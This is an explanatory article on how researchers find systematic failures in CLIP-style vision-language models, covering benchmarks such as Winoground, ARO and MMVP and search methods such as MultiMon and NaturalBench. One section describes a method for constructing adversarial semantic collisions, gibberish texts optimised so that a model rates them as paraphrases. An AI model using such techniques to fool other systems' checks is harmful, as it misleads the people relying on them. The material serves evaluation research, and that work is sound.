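# Automated discovery of systematic failures in vision-language systems

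## Image-text systems and the failures their evaluators miss

Vision-language systems connect images with text. Some generate an image from a written prompt or answer questions about a photograph, while others only score how well a caption fits an image, which is enough to run an image search. Their mistakes often follow a pattern. For example, an image generator that ignores the "no" in one prompt may well ignore it in most prompts. Automated discovery methods find such patterns by searching a large collection of captions or images for cases that a system gets wrong, then using a language model to describe the pattern. Much of this work concerns CLIP because it is a component of so many other systems.

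### How CLIP turns captions and images into numbers

An encoder is a network that turns text or an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Their embeddings have the same length, so a program can compare a picture with a sentence directly. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with text from the internet.

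In training, the encoders turn each batch of N image-caption pairs into N image embeddings and N text embeddings. The training program then computes the similarity of every image to every caption, which gives an N-by-N table. The N diagonal entries are for the true pairs. Each row works as a multiple-choice question about which caption goes with a given image, and each column as one about which image goes with a given caption. The program adjusts both encoders to raise the diagonal entries and lower the other N² − N. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so every image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

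The similarity in that table is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Suppose three captions had the two-number embeddings (3, 4), (4, 3) and (4, −3), each of length 5. For the first two captions, the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24, so the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For the first and last, the numerator is 12 − 12 = 0, so the embeddings are at right angles. Doubling the first embedding to (6, 8) would not change these similarities, because only direction counts. A similarity of 1 means exactly the same direction, so embeddings with a similarity of 0.96 are close but still distinct. This small difference becomes important below.

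### What other systems build on the encoders

A text-to-image system first passes the prompt through a text encoder. In the Stable Diffusion family, the generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Its cross-attention layers blend the text embeddings into the emerging picture, weighting each one according to how well it matches the image features, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced cross-attention as a way to steer such generators with text. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP's text encoder, and version 2.0 uses one from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation, according to *Illustrious* (2024). Their successor SDXL uses one of each. The two encoders output 768 and 1,280 numbers, which SDXL joins into a list of 2,048 (*Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward*, 2026).

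If two prompts had exactly the same embeddings, the generator would receive the same input for both and could not distinguish them. High similarity makes a wrong picture likely but not certain, because the usual cosine comparison uses a single embedding for the whole sentence, while the generator's cross-attention uses a separate embedding for each word or word fragment. Some generators also do not depend on CLIP, such as Google's Imagen, which uses the language model T5 as its text encoder.

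Generative vision-language models, which take an image and a text and write an answer, more often reuse the image encoder of a CLIP-style model. A language model then writes the answer from the encoder's output. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, name LLaVA, PaliGemma and Qwen3-VL as models with CLIP-style encoders.

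### Faults that researchers guessed at

Researchers usually look for faults with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with known answers. Someone has to choose the items, and researchers found CLIP's best-known weakness because they already suspected it.

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) builds on the observation that language models are often insensitive to word order. Four experts wrote 400 examples, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, like "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree". A model earns the group score for an example only if it prefers the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption, which means both correct pairings must outscore both wrong ones. The four scores can be ranked in 24 orders, and 4 of those meet this condition, so random scores pass 16.67% of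 the time.

CLIP passed 8.00% of the examples, while crowd workers passed 85.50%. Every model in the study scored below chance, which can happen when a model prefers one of the two images regardless of the caption, because it then fails every time. Thrush and colleagues saw signs of this preference in examples where both images came from the same photo series, on which most models scored zero.

Four hundred examples are too few to show which relations a model gets wrong, and the examples also required common sense and world knowledge. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, therefore built ARO (attribution, relation and order), with more than 50,000 cases. A "bag of words" is a representation that records which words occur but not how they fit together. In each case, the model sees an image and chooses between the true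 caption and a rearranged one, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". BLIP, another model of the time, gave the rearranged caption in this example 81% probability. CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time on attributes and 63% on relations, where guessing gives 50%.

Standard tests had missed the models' insensitivity to word order because they mostly measured retrieval, which means finding the image that belongs to a caption in a large collection. Yuksekgonul and colleagues scrambled the word order of captions in two standard retrieval datasets and retested the models, and most models' performance fell very little. A model can find the photo of a horse eating grass by recognizing only "horse" and "grass", since the collection holds no photo of grass eating a horse. CLIP's training also gives the model little reason to learn word order, because a batch seldom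 includes the swapped caption as a wrong answer. When the team fine-tuned CLIP with swapped captions and similar-looking images in each batch, its accuracy on relations rose to 81%.

That result supports their explanation, with two reservations. First, the fine-tuning used the same kind of swap as the test, and Miranda and colleagues found that the gains from such training do not consistently carry over to unfamiliar images. Second, biases in how ARO built its wrong captions helped models pick them out without seeing the image. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) recounts that SugarCrepe, a later benchmark, corrected these biases by using fluent wrong captions, which brought models that never see the image down to chance.

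Later experiments also changed the diagnosis. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) found that CLIP's embeddings contain the information about which colour belongs to which object, but that it is lost when text and image are compared. On computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes, CLIP picked the right caption over the swapped one only 56% of the time. Yet a linear classifier given only the image embedding named the colour of a given object with 96% accuracy on combinations absent from its training, and with text embeddings the accuracy was 100%. Miranda and colleagues reached a similar view by matching phrases to cut-out regions of the image instead of comparing one embedding with another. On their own benchmark of swapped captions, this raised average group scores from between 1 and 9 points to between 25 and 56, with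 the encoders unchanged.

Automated discovery usually infers failures from high cosine similarity. That inference can be wrong, because two captions with a similarity of 0.96 may still differ in a way that a later component can detect.

The weakness persists. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) tested 22 CLIP-style models on pairs of images that differ by a single edit, such as a tin changed from red to blue, and all 22 scored at or below chance. They argue that older benchmarks were too easy because their paired images come from different scenes and differ in 97% of their pixels on average, compared with 8% in CompoSET.

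Generative models do far better, at least on Winoground. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, report a group score of 69.75 for GPT-4.1 and 10.25 for SigLIP-B16, a CLIP-style model. They also consider the group score too strict. If a model only has to give the correct pairing of both images with both captions a higher total than the swapped pairing, GPT-4.1 scores 91.38 and SigLIP-B16 scores 67. But guessing scores 50 under that rule, and the human score of 85.5 comes from people who judged one image and one caption at a time, so describing GPT-4.1's result as "above human" calls for some caution.

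A benchmark of any size covers only what its designers thought of and found practical to build. Winoground and ARO both started from a hunch about word order, which limited the failures they could find. Winoground only pairs captions that have the same words, and ARO makes its wrong captions by rearranging true ones. Neither can contrast "a shelf with a few books" with "a shelf with many books", because the words themselves differ. CompoSET is broader, with sixteen kinds of edit that include counts, but it leaves out age, gender and size, among others, as too subjective or too hard to control.

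### Individual and systematic failures

The bookshelf captions come from MultiMon, a system presented in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023). MultiMon looks for faults without starting from a list of suspected ones. In one pipeline, it searches a corpus for erroneous agreement (inputs that produce the same output but should not), uses a language model to describe the pattern, and generates new test captions from that description.

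Two terms from this work are used throughout the subject. An individual failure is one input, or pair of inputs, that a system handles wrongly. A systematic failure is a pattern of failures described in words that someone can use to produce new failing inputs.

CLIP's text encoder gives nearly the same embedding to "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books", but this single failure doesn't show why. The encoder may ignore quantifiers, ignore any change of a single word, or lose detail whenever a caption mentions shelves. These explanations predict different results for new captions, so they can be tested. If the encoder ignores quantifiers, it should also have trouble distinguishing few from many cyclists on a street, or some from many boats in a harbour, but not necessarily a red shelf from a blue one. Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 write 82 new pairs from GPT-4's own description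 of the quantifier failure, and 98.7% of them had a CLIP similarity above the team's threshold for failure.

A low benchmark score is much less informative. CLIP's score of 8.00 on Winoground indicates that something is wrong, but an engineer can't tell from it which prompts to worry about. Separate scores for each category help, and ARO gives them for individual relations. A category name such as "spatial relations" roughly describes a failure, but the benchmark's designer had to supply it in advance.

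Adversarial perturbations cause the opposite error. An attacker makes a change that should not matter, such as altering pixels too slightly for anyone to see, and the output changes, whereas the change in the bookshelf example should matter but barely affects the embedding. Attackers also tend to find their perturbations by numerical optimisation against a particular model, and a person could seldom describe the result in words and repeat it by hand on a new image.

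The most similar problem is finding subgroups on which a classifier does badly. Several research teams have written programs that search a classifier's test data for a subset with many errors, such as photographs of cows on beaches, and then use a vision-language model to choose a description of that subset. A good description would let somebody collect new photographs that the classifier gets wrong. But counting the errors requires the right label for every image, and, as Tong and colleagues point out, these methods test descriptions that people fixed beforehand. Image generators have no such labels, since nobody has a record of the correct picture for each of half a million captions, and many different pictures would be correct anyway.

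## Finding failures without labels: captions that an encoder confuses

MultiMon avoids the need for labels by comparing two captions at a time. The same picture can't be correct for both "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups", so a system that treats the two captions as the same has made a mistake. Nobody has to decide what the correct picture for either caption looks like to recognize this.

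### The argument from erroneous agreement

This is the erroneous agreement that Tong and colleagues search for. Spelled out in full, the argument runs:

1. Two inputs differ in meaning.
2. The system gives the same output for both.
3. Any output that is correct for one of the inputs is wrong for the other.
4. So the system's output is wrong for at least one of them.

If the generator draws three cups both times, it has failed on "many"; if it draws twenty, it has failed on "few"; and if it draws a dog, it has failed on both. Someone has to look at the picture to know which of these happened, but a search for failures can skip that step because at least one of the two images is wrong in every case.

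Tong and colleagues leave the third premise implicit and argue only from a difference in meaning, which isn't enough. "A dog" and "a dog on a beach" mean different things, but a picture of a dog on a beach is correct for both.

There is also a complication with "the same output". Image generators start from random noise, so even a single prompt gives a different picture each time. The argument still works with probabilities. Suppose the encoder gives two captions identical embeddings, so that the generator draws from the same range of pictures for both. Let *p* be the chance that a picture is correct for the first caption and *q* the chance that it is correct for the second. If no picture is correct for both, then

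$$p+q\le 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad (1-p)+(1-q)\ge 1.$$

The two error rates add up to at least 1, so the generator fails at least half the time on average across the two captions. For example, a generator that always draws three cups never fails on "few" and always fails on "many".

### How MultiMon searches a corpus

Finding such pairs by generating a picture for every caption and comparing the pictures would be slow. Tong and colleagues report that some of the systems they tested needed more than a minute per output. At one minute each, half a million captions would take almost a year on one machine, and a program would still have to decide afterwards which pictures count as the same.

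MultiMon approximates both parts of the test by comparing the captions' embeddings. It takes high cosine similarity under CLIP as a sign that two captions would produce the same output, since many generators receive the prompt only through CLIP's text encoder. It takes low cosine similarity under a second encoder, called the reference encoder, as a sign that the captions differ in meaning. The reference encoder was DistilRoBERTa, a compact text-only language model.

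The search has four steps:

1. Embed every caption in the corpus with CLIP's text encoder and with the reference encoder.
2. Compute both similarities for every possible pair of captions.
3. Keep only the pairs with a reference similarity below 0.7.
4. Rank these by CLIP similarity and return the top 150.

Some invented numbers show why the search needs both encoders:

| Pair of captions | CLIP similarity | Reference similarity | Result |
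|---|---|---|---|
| "a table with a few cups" / "a table with many cups" | 0.96 | 0.65 | Kept, near the top of the ranking |
| "a table with a few cups" / "a few cups on a table" | 0.97 | 0.93 | Dropped as a paraphrase |
| "a table with a few cups" / "a dog on a beach" | 0.40 | 0.05 | Passes the filter but ranks too low |

Selecting pairs by high CLIP similarity alone would mostly return paraphrases, which *should* have similar embeddings, and selecting by low reference-encoder similarity alone would return almost any two unrelated captions. Pairs reach the top 150 only if their CLIP embeddings are similar and their reference embeddings are not.

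The main text describes the ranking, but the pseudocode in the paper's appendix (Algorithm 1) leaves it out. The pseudocode keeps each pair whose reference similarity is at or below the threshold and passes these pairs to the language model without computing a CLIP similarity. Anyone who followed it literally would collect mostly pairs like the cups and the dog.

The search generates no images. It runs each caption through each encoder once, and each comparison after that is a short calculation on two lists of numbers. A graphics processor can do billions of these per second. The search doesn't require CLIP, and Tong and colleagues also ran it with the T5 text encoder.

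### How many pairs the search flags

Tong and colleagues searched two corpora. MS-COCO is a collection of photo captions, from which they used 616,767. The number of ways to pair up *n* captions is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so this gives

$$\frac{616{,}767\times 616{,}766}{2}\approx 1.9\times 10^{11}$$

pairs. MultiMon flagged 2,131,440 of them, about 1 in 90,000. The other corpus was SNLI, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another. Its 157,351 sentences form about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ pairs, of which MultiMon flagged 33,922, or about 1 in 365,000.

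The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of sentences, so even a very low rate of confusion produces many candidates. MS-COCO had about four times as many sentences as SNLI and therefore fifteen times as many pairs, but it produced 63 times as many flagged pairs, so size explains only part of the difference. Another likely reason is that MS-COCO has about five captions for each photograph, written by different people, so it contains many captions that closely resemble each other, including many that fit the same picture.

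These totals count possible failures, not confirmed ones, because nobody checked two million pairs. They also depend on a cut-off that the paper doesn't give. Tong and colleagues must have required some minimum CLIP similarity, because nearly any two unrelated captions would pass the reference filter alone.

The language model that looks for patterns receives only the 150 most similar pairs, because no more fitted in its prompt. For MS-COCO, this is about 1 in 14,000 of the flagged pairs. These pairs give the strongest evidence of agreement, but they may not be a varied sample. If pairs that differ in a "not" tend to have a similarity of 0.98 and pairs that differ in a colour tend to have 0.94, the first kind could fill the list even if the second were far more common.

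### Nearly the same embedding is not the same output

The probability argument above assumed identical embeddings, while the search finds embeddings that are only very similar. How much room does that leave? For two embeddings scaled to length 1, the distance between them follows from their cosine similarity:

$$\|u-v\|=\sqrt{2-2\cos(u,v)}$$

Two embeddings can differ considerably even when their similarity is close to 1. A similarity of 0.99 corresponds to a distance of 0.14, and a similarity of 0.95 to a distance of 0.32, almost a third of the length of either embedding.

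Negation is one of the failures that MultiMon reported. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured how the text embeddings of CLIP-style models change when "X" becomes "not X". The embedding moved by 31% of its length, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.95. The direction of the shift was fairly consistent across concepts. Shifts for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 with each other, whereas unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would be close to 0. A later component could therefore, in principle, learn to use this shift.

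To allow for this, let δ be the largest amount by which the chance of getting any given kind of picture differs between the two captions. The two error rates then add up to at least 1 − δ instead of 1. If δ is 0.1, the average error rate is at least 45%, and if δ is 1, the bound is 0. Cosine similarity doesn't determine δ, because a generator may ignore a large difference between embeddings or amplify a small one.

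Tong and colleagues acknowledge that a later system could use even a small difference between two embeddings to produce separate images. They set their threshold for failure, 0.88, by inspecting generated pictures. A pair that the search returns is best read as a prediction that a generator using this encoder will have trouble with at least one of the two captions.

### Differences that the reference encoder misses

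The reference encoder has to recognise that two captions differ in meaning. If it has the same weakness as CLIP, it treats the captions as paraphrases and the search drops the pair. The search therefore can't find a failure that both encoders share, however often it occurs in the corpus.

This is a real concern because text encoders tend to share some weaknesses. Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) compared 60 sentence encoders on pairs of nearly identical sentences in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*. They took 1,000 sentences from Reddit comments and made six altered versions of each. Three versions replaced a word with a synonym (for example, "illegal" with "illegitimate"), an antonym or an unrelated word. One introduced a typo, and two negated the sentence in different places. An encoder that captures meaning well should give the synonym version a higher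 similarity score to the original than the negated versions.

Whether an encoder did so depended mainly on its training data. Encoders trained only on questions and their answers hardly reacted to negation, presumably because "it is" and "it is not" can both answer the same question. Those trained on paraphrase data reacted strongly to negations and antonyms, except for one very small model. Chiang and colleagues attribute this to the inference datasets in that data, which teach an encoder to separate a sentence from one that contradicts it. But for most encoders trained on all the available data, 1.17 billion pairs, the negated sentence was closer to the original than the synonym version was. Inference data made up only 0.24% of that training set.

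Other encoders have the same problem. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with the SONAR encoder. Two long sentences about research grants, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available", had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose text encoders rate a headline as closer to its own negation than to a paraphrase.

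*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) offers the explanation that cosine similarity mostly tracks how much the wording has changed. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every word. In Frias's examples, a sentence and its reversal shared about 72% of their combined vocabulary, while a sentence and a complete rewording shared about 6%. The encoders looked better when Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with the same amount of overlap. The two strongest of nine set-ups gave the paraphrase the higher score in 79% to 90% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. These percentages are rough because each condition had only ten pairs.

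Frias also examined a working system that uses cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. The system's encoder scored all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning at 0.83 or higher, including 0.96 for a change from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug". If MultiMon had used that encoder as its reference with a cut-off of 0.7, it would have dropped all 56 as paraphrases. A higher cut-off wouldn't have solved the problem, because the 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, overlapping with the changed ones.

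MultiMon used a different encoder, so these numbers don't carry over directly, but the same trade-off applies. Tong and colleagues say they chose a low threshold to keep duplicates out, and that many pairs with different meanings score above it. Their later labelling of new pairs supports this, since most pairs described visibly different pictures at every level of DistilRoBERTa similarity, including above 0.7. The filter therefore discards many good candidates, probably including a large share of the one-word changes that would be the clearest examples.

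Losing some pairs hardly matters when only 150 are chosen from two million, but losing a whole kind of failure does. Negation is on MultiMon's list, so the reference encoder, DistilRoBERTa, must have separated at least some negated captions from their partners. But if it never separates captions that differ in some other way, that kind of failure would be missing from the results, and readers would have no way to tell.

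The paper identifies the encoder only as "DistilRoBERTa", and several sentence encoders derive from that model. *Paraphrase Data*, a page from the widely used encoder library Sentence Transformers, lists two. Both were trained on AllNLI, a collection that contains SNLI, and the newer one was also trained on MS-COCO captions. If MultiMon used either of them, its reference encoder had already been trained on some of the text that MultiMon searched. For SNLI, that training also used people's judgements about which sentences contradict each other. The search itself would still need no labels, but its measure of "different meaning" would depend partly on those earlier judgements.

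Adding a second reference encoder with different training data would be an easy remedy. Chiang and colleagues found that encoders with almost equal scores on standard similarity benchmarks can behave very differently on their altered sentences. A search that accepted a pair when *either* reference encoder distinguished the two captions would miss fewer failures, but it would also let in more paraphrases.

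### Different captions that fit the same picture

Even a perfect judge of meaning would accept some pairs that aren't failures, because two captions with different meanings can still fit the same picture. One example pair in the MultiMon paper is "two girls walking down the street" and "two women walking down the street". A generator that draws two eighteen-year-olds for both captions has arguably made no mistake.

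Tong and colleagues measured how often this happens. Two of them labelled pictures for 100 caption pairs that GPT-4 had written from MultiMon's descriptions, and they marked around 9% of the pairs as visually identical. This low rate applies to newly written pairs, for which GPT-4 was instructed to write captions that would correspond to different images. The search has no such requirement, so the share could well be higher among pairs taken directly from MS-COCO, which has several captions per photograph.

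Whether confusing two captions counts as a failure also depends on what the system produces. A single still image can fit both "a wind turbine at rest" and "a wind turbine in motion", so confusing them may be harmless in an image generator. In a video generator, it may be a real failure, because a video that is correct for one caption is wrong for the other.

The argument requires captions that are incompatible, but the reference encoder measures only how similar they are. A short caption and a more detailed one can score well below 0.7 even though a picture that fits the detailed caption also fits the short one. Models trained for natural language inference seem better suited to the job, since they judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Frias tried one in place of cosine similarity. It scored 0.83 at separating faithful rewrites from changed ones on one set of examples, but only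 0.53 on a separately written set, where guessing gives 0.5. This was a single small test on instructions rather than captions, but it suggests that switching to a different kind of model doesn't automatically fix the filter.

### Errors that involve only one caption

Some errors never produce agreement between two captions. A generator might draw hands with six fingers for both "a woman waving" and "a man holding a cup", but the encoder gives these captions clearly different embeddings, so the search misses the error. The same is true of any fault that arises after the encoder has embedded the captions correctly. Tong and colleagues list failures that erroneous agreement doesn't catch among the areas where MultiMon could improve.

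Even when a caption has a natural partner, the search can find the pair only if the corpus contains both. A corpus of photo captions may well include "a lion hunting a gazelle", but probably not "a gazelle hunting a lion". The search can therefore discover that an encoder ignores who does what to whom only from pairs in which both captions describe ordinary scenes, such as "a man teaching a woman" and "a woman teaching a man".

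MultiMon also misses failures in which a system gives two paraphrases very different outputs, as when it handles "a room without chairs" correctly but not "a room with no chairs". It searches only for pairs of captions that CLIP embeds similarly and the reference encoder does not. Finding the paraphrase failures would require the reverse search.

### Constructing a partner instead of searching for one

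Before MultiMon, *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020) showed how to construct confusable texts without a corpus. A semantic collision is a text that is unrelated to a given text but that a model judges similar to it. Song and colleagues describe it as the inverse of an adversarial perturbation.

Their program starts with a text of fixed length, with a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary at each position. Because the weights can change by tiny amounts, the program can calculate which changes would raise the model's similarity score, and it applies them step by step. It then replaces each mixture with an actual word, keeping several of the best partial texts as it goes, and repeats the process until the score stops rising. To keep the result unrelated to the original, the program bars the original's content words and the 500 to 2,000 words the model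 rates most similar to it.

Given a question about whether cannabis oil cures cancer, the method produced a text beginning "Pay off your mortgage der Seller chem Wad", which the model classified as a paraphrase with at least 99% confidence. Across 1,000 pairs of questions from Quora, the model classified 97.3% of the collisions as paraphrases. The rate was 88.8% for a variant that used a language model to keep the text readable.

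Tong and colleagues call this the closest work to their own and suggest that it could replace MultiMon's search step. That would remove the need for a corpus, since the program can build a partner for any text. But there are good reasons to prefer searching. Constructing collisions requires full access to the model's parameters, whereas the search needs only its embeddings. The collisions also tend to be specific to one model. Of the unconstrained collisions built for one BERT model, 64.5% also worked on a copy trained from a different random seed, but none worked on RoBERTa, a related model with different initial training. Most importantly for MultiMon, a string of unrelated words is an individual failure that suggests no pattern. People wrote the captions in MS-COCO to describe real photographs, so a confusion between two of them is more likely to affect a user and easier to put into words.

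Constructed collisions also need a separate check of meaning. Song and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares texts through the embeddings of their words, to check that their collisions were unrelated to the originals. The Quora collisions scored between −0.34 and −0.09, against 0.68 for true paraphrases. This check is hardly necessary for gibberish, since anyone can see that the texts are unrelated. It is much harder to do automatically when the two texts differ only in that one has "few" where the other has "many".

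## Confused images and wrongly accepted captions

MultiMon searches for captions that CLIP's text encoder confuses, and these confusions mainly affect image generators. Models that answer questions about photographs depend instead on the image encoder, which can make the equivalent mistake of giving two different photographs nearly the same embedding. When CLIP compares a photograph with text, it can also score another photograph's caption above the right one. A program can search ordinary image collections for both mistakes, but this takes more human work than MultiMon does.

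### Photographs that CLIP confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), whose first author also led the work on MultiMon, extends the search for erroneous agreement to images. The team embedded photographs from two large public collections, ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, with CLIP and, as a reference, with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. They then searched for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 under CLIP and below 0.6 under DINOv2, which they called CLIP-blind pairs.

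CLIP's training does little to reward encoding details that captions rarely mention, such as which way a dog is facing, because they don't help match a photograph with its caption. DINOv2 was trained without captions, so this doesn't apply to it, though it may still miss other details that CLIP also misses.

The argument from erroneous agreement needs an extra step here, because many answers are correct for two different photographs. For example, "a dog" is correct whether the dog faces left or right. Agreement is an error only when the question has different answers for the two photographs.

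People therefore had to look at the pairs, pick out a difference in each and write a question about it, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" They did this for 150 pairs, which makes 300 questions because a model sees one image at a time. Each question has two options. The resulting benchmark is called MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns). *ESC* (2026), which still uses it, explains that a model can't succeed by relying on what is usually true, because the two images share a question but need different answers.

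A model earns a point only if it answers correctly for both images, so random guessing scores ½ × ½ = 25% on average. A model that can't distinguish the images gives the same answer for both, so it gets one wrong and scores 0.

Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the 300 questions correctly on average, getting about 13 wrong. The models are scored on pairs of questions, and a pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. If every human error fell in a different pair, the volunteers would have failed 13 of the 150 pairs. On the models' scale, the human score is therefore between 91.4% and 95.7%.

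In late 2023, GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model with image input, scored 38.7%. Google's Gemini was the only other model above 25%. The open model LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%, and its predecessor LLaVA scored 5.5%, about what a model would score if it nearly always repeated its answer.

GPT-4V scored 40.3% when the team swapped the order of the options, and 37.3% when the team labelled them with numbers instead of letters, so a preference for option (a) can't explain many of the errors. The team concluded that the vision encoder was at fault, but this test can't establish that. The scores would be the same if the encoder recorded the dog's direction and the language model failed to use it.

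### Nine patterns from 150 pairs

To find out what the pairs had in common, the team gave GPT-4 the questions and answer options and asked which general patterns the encoder struggled with. GPT-4 named nine. The team then turned some of the questions into short descriptions and added a few more, so that each pattern had 15 pairs of images with a description for each image. This second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, tests CLIP-style models without a language model. A model passes a pair if it matches both descriptions to the right images, and randomly guessing an image for each description would pass 25% of pairs.

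The table shows how many pairs, out of 15, each of three models passed. Two are versions of OpenAI's CLIP that take images of different sizes. The third, DFN, is a CLIP-style model with more than twice as many parameters, and it did best of the ten models tested.

| Pattern | CLIP, 224 pixels | CLIP, 336 pixels | DFN, 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Presence of specific features | 2 | 3 | 4 |
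| State and condition | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Quantity and count | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Position and relations | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Colour and appearance | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| Structure and physical characteristics | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Text | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| **All 135 pairs** | **19.3%** | **20.0%** | **39.3%** |

*Eyes Wide Shut?* reports that larger models and more training data helped with only two patterns, colour and state, and left the other seven unsolved. No model passed 40% of the pairs, so the overall result is solid, but the count of seven is less certain. DFN passed eight pairs on viewpoint, as many as the smaller CLIP passed on colour, and the two versions of CLIP differ by five pairs on colour. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026), which uses the benchmark to evaluate a way of retraining CLIP, cautions against interpreting individual category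 scores from a single run, because one pair is worth 6.67 points. Size alone doesn't predict the ranking. The largest model, with five billion parameters, passed 33.3% of the pairs and ranked below DFN, which has just under one billion.

The names of the patterns also depend on the people who wrote the questions, because GPT-4 read their questions but never saw the photographs. If two pictures of a dog differed in both the direction it faced and the colour of its collar, GPT-4 read about whichever difference the question writer chose. The nine patterns therefore summarise what people noticed in 150 pairs, and there is no estimate of how common each pattern is among all CLIP-blind pairs.

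Some names are also too broad to help produce new failing inputs. "Presence of specific features", for example, could describe almost any difference between two pictures. "Orientation and direction" is more useful because it suggests photographing the same object from the left and from the right.

### MMVP scores since 2024

Later models do much better, but the published scores need careful reading. Wizwand's *vision understanding* leaderboard, compiled from published results, lists GPT-5 at 86.33% on MMVP. MMVP has 150 pairs, so the nearest possible pair scores are 86.00% (129 pairs) and 86.67% (130 pairs). Answering 259 of the 300 individual questions correctly gives 86.33%, so the score probably counts questions rather than pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

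GPT-5 would have made 41 errors, which puts its pair score between 72.7% and 86.0%. The score would be lowest if each error fell in a different pair, making 41 failed pairs, and highest if as many errors as possible came two to a pair, making 21. Even the lowest score is nearly twice GPT-4V's 38.7%, but the highest is still below the human range of 91.4% to 95.7%.

The same reasoning applies to Qwen 2.5 VL, an open model that Wizwand's *Multimodal Visual Pattern Understanding on MMVP* lists at 77.67%. That corresponds to 233 correct answers and a pair score between 55.3% and 77.3%. The list also includes a 2024 version of LLaVA-1.5 at 31.3%, but that is a pair score, so comparing the two numbers directly overstates the progress.

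*AMVICC* (2026) kept the stricter rule, scoring 11 models by pairs, and found that many of them failed on the same patterns. Llama 3.2 90B Vision did best, and its only failure mode under pair scoring was quantity and count. The study then used the nine patterns to test three image generators.

MMVP has been public since early 2024, so some of the improvement may come from models that were trained on its images or questions. The search that produced its pairs also used one version of CLIP. A high score shows that a model can handle those 150 pairs, but a new search with the model's own encoder might return different ones.

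### Captions accepted for the wrong photograph

*NaturalBench* (2024) starts from errors in matching images with text. Take two photographs, *i*₀ and *i*₁, with their captions *t*₀ and *t*₁, and let *S*(*i*, *t*) be the similarity that CLIP gives to an image and a text. The pair is a mismatch if at least one of these inequalities holds:

$$
\begin{aligned}
S(i_0,t_0)&<S(i_0,t_1), & \quad S(i_0,t_0)&<S(i_1,t_0),\\
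S(i_1,t_1)&<S(i_0,t_1), & \quad S(i_1,t_1)&<S(i_1,t_0).
\end{aligned}
$$

In each case, a wrong combination scores higher than a right one. Suppose CLIP gave these scores, which are invented:

| | *t*₀: "a brown dog chases a white dog" | *t*₁: "a white dog chases a brown dog" |
|---|---|---|
| *i*₀: the brown dog is chasing | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| *i*₁: the white dog is chasing | 0.33 | 0.34 |

CLIP scores the right caption higher for both photographs, by 0.31 to 0.29 for one and 0.34 to 0.33 for the other. But a search for "a brown dog chases a white dog" returns the wrong photograph first, because that photograph scores 0.33 with the caption and the right one scores only 0.31, which makes this a mismatch.

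The condition is the same as failing Winoground's group score. CLIP would pass here under the more lenient rule of comparing only totals, since the two correct combinations add up to 0.65 and the two incorrect ones to 0.62.

This search needs no reference encoder, but it needs captions that people have already matched to photographs. It also assumes that one photograph's caption is wrong for the other, but "two dogs playing in a field" could describe both photographs of the chase.

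### How the mismatches became a benchmark

The team first applied the search to Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs:

1. A program found pairs that both a version of CLIP and another model, BLIP-2, mismatched. It kept one randomly chosen partner for each photograph, which left about 2,000 pairs.
2. Annotators discarded about 800 pairs in which one caption could describe both photographs.
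3. For each remaining pair, GPT-4 read the two captions and wrote two questions. The answer to one question had to be "yes" for the first caption and "no" for the second, and the other question had to reverse this.
4. Two annotators answered each question for each photograph, with "unanswerable" as a third choice. The team kept an item only if both gave the intended answer, and otherwise asked GPT-4 for new questions up to three times.

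The 800 discarded pairs, 40% of the apparent errors, were not real errors, even though two models had agreed on them. Among the caption pairs that GPT-4 wrote for MultiMon, the share was only around 9%.

Checking the answers matters because GPT-4 worked from captions, which leave out much of what a photograph shows. For example, it wrote the question "Is the motorcyclist wearing a red and white uniform?" for a pair in which both motorcyclists wore one. The annotators saw this and removed the question.

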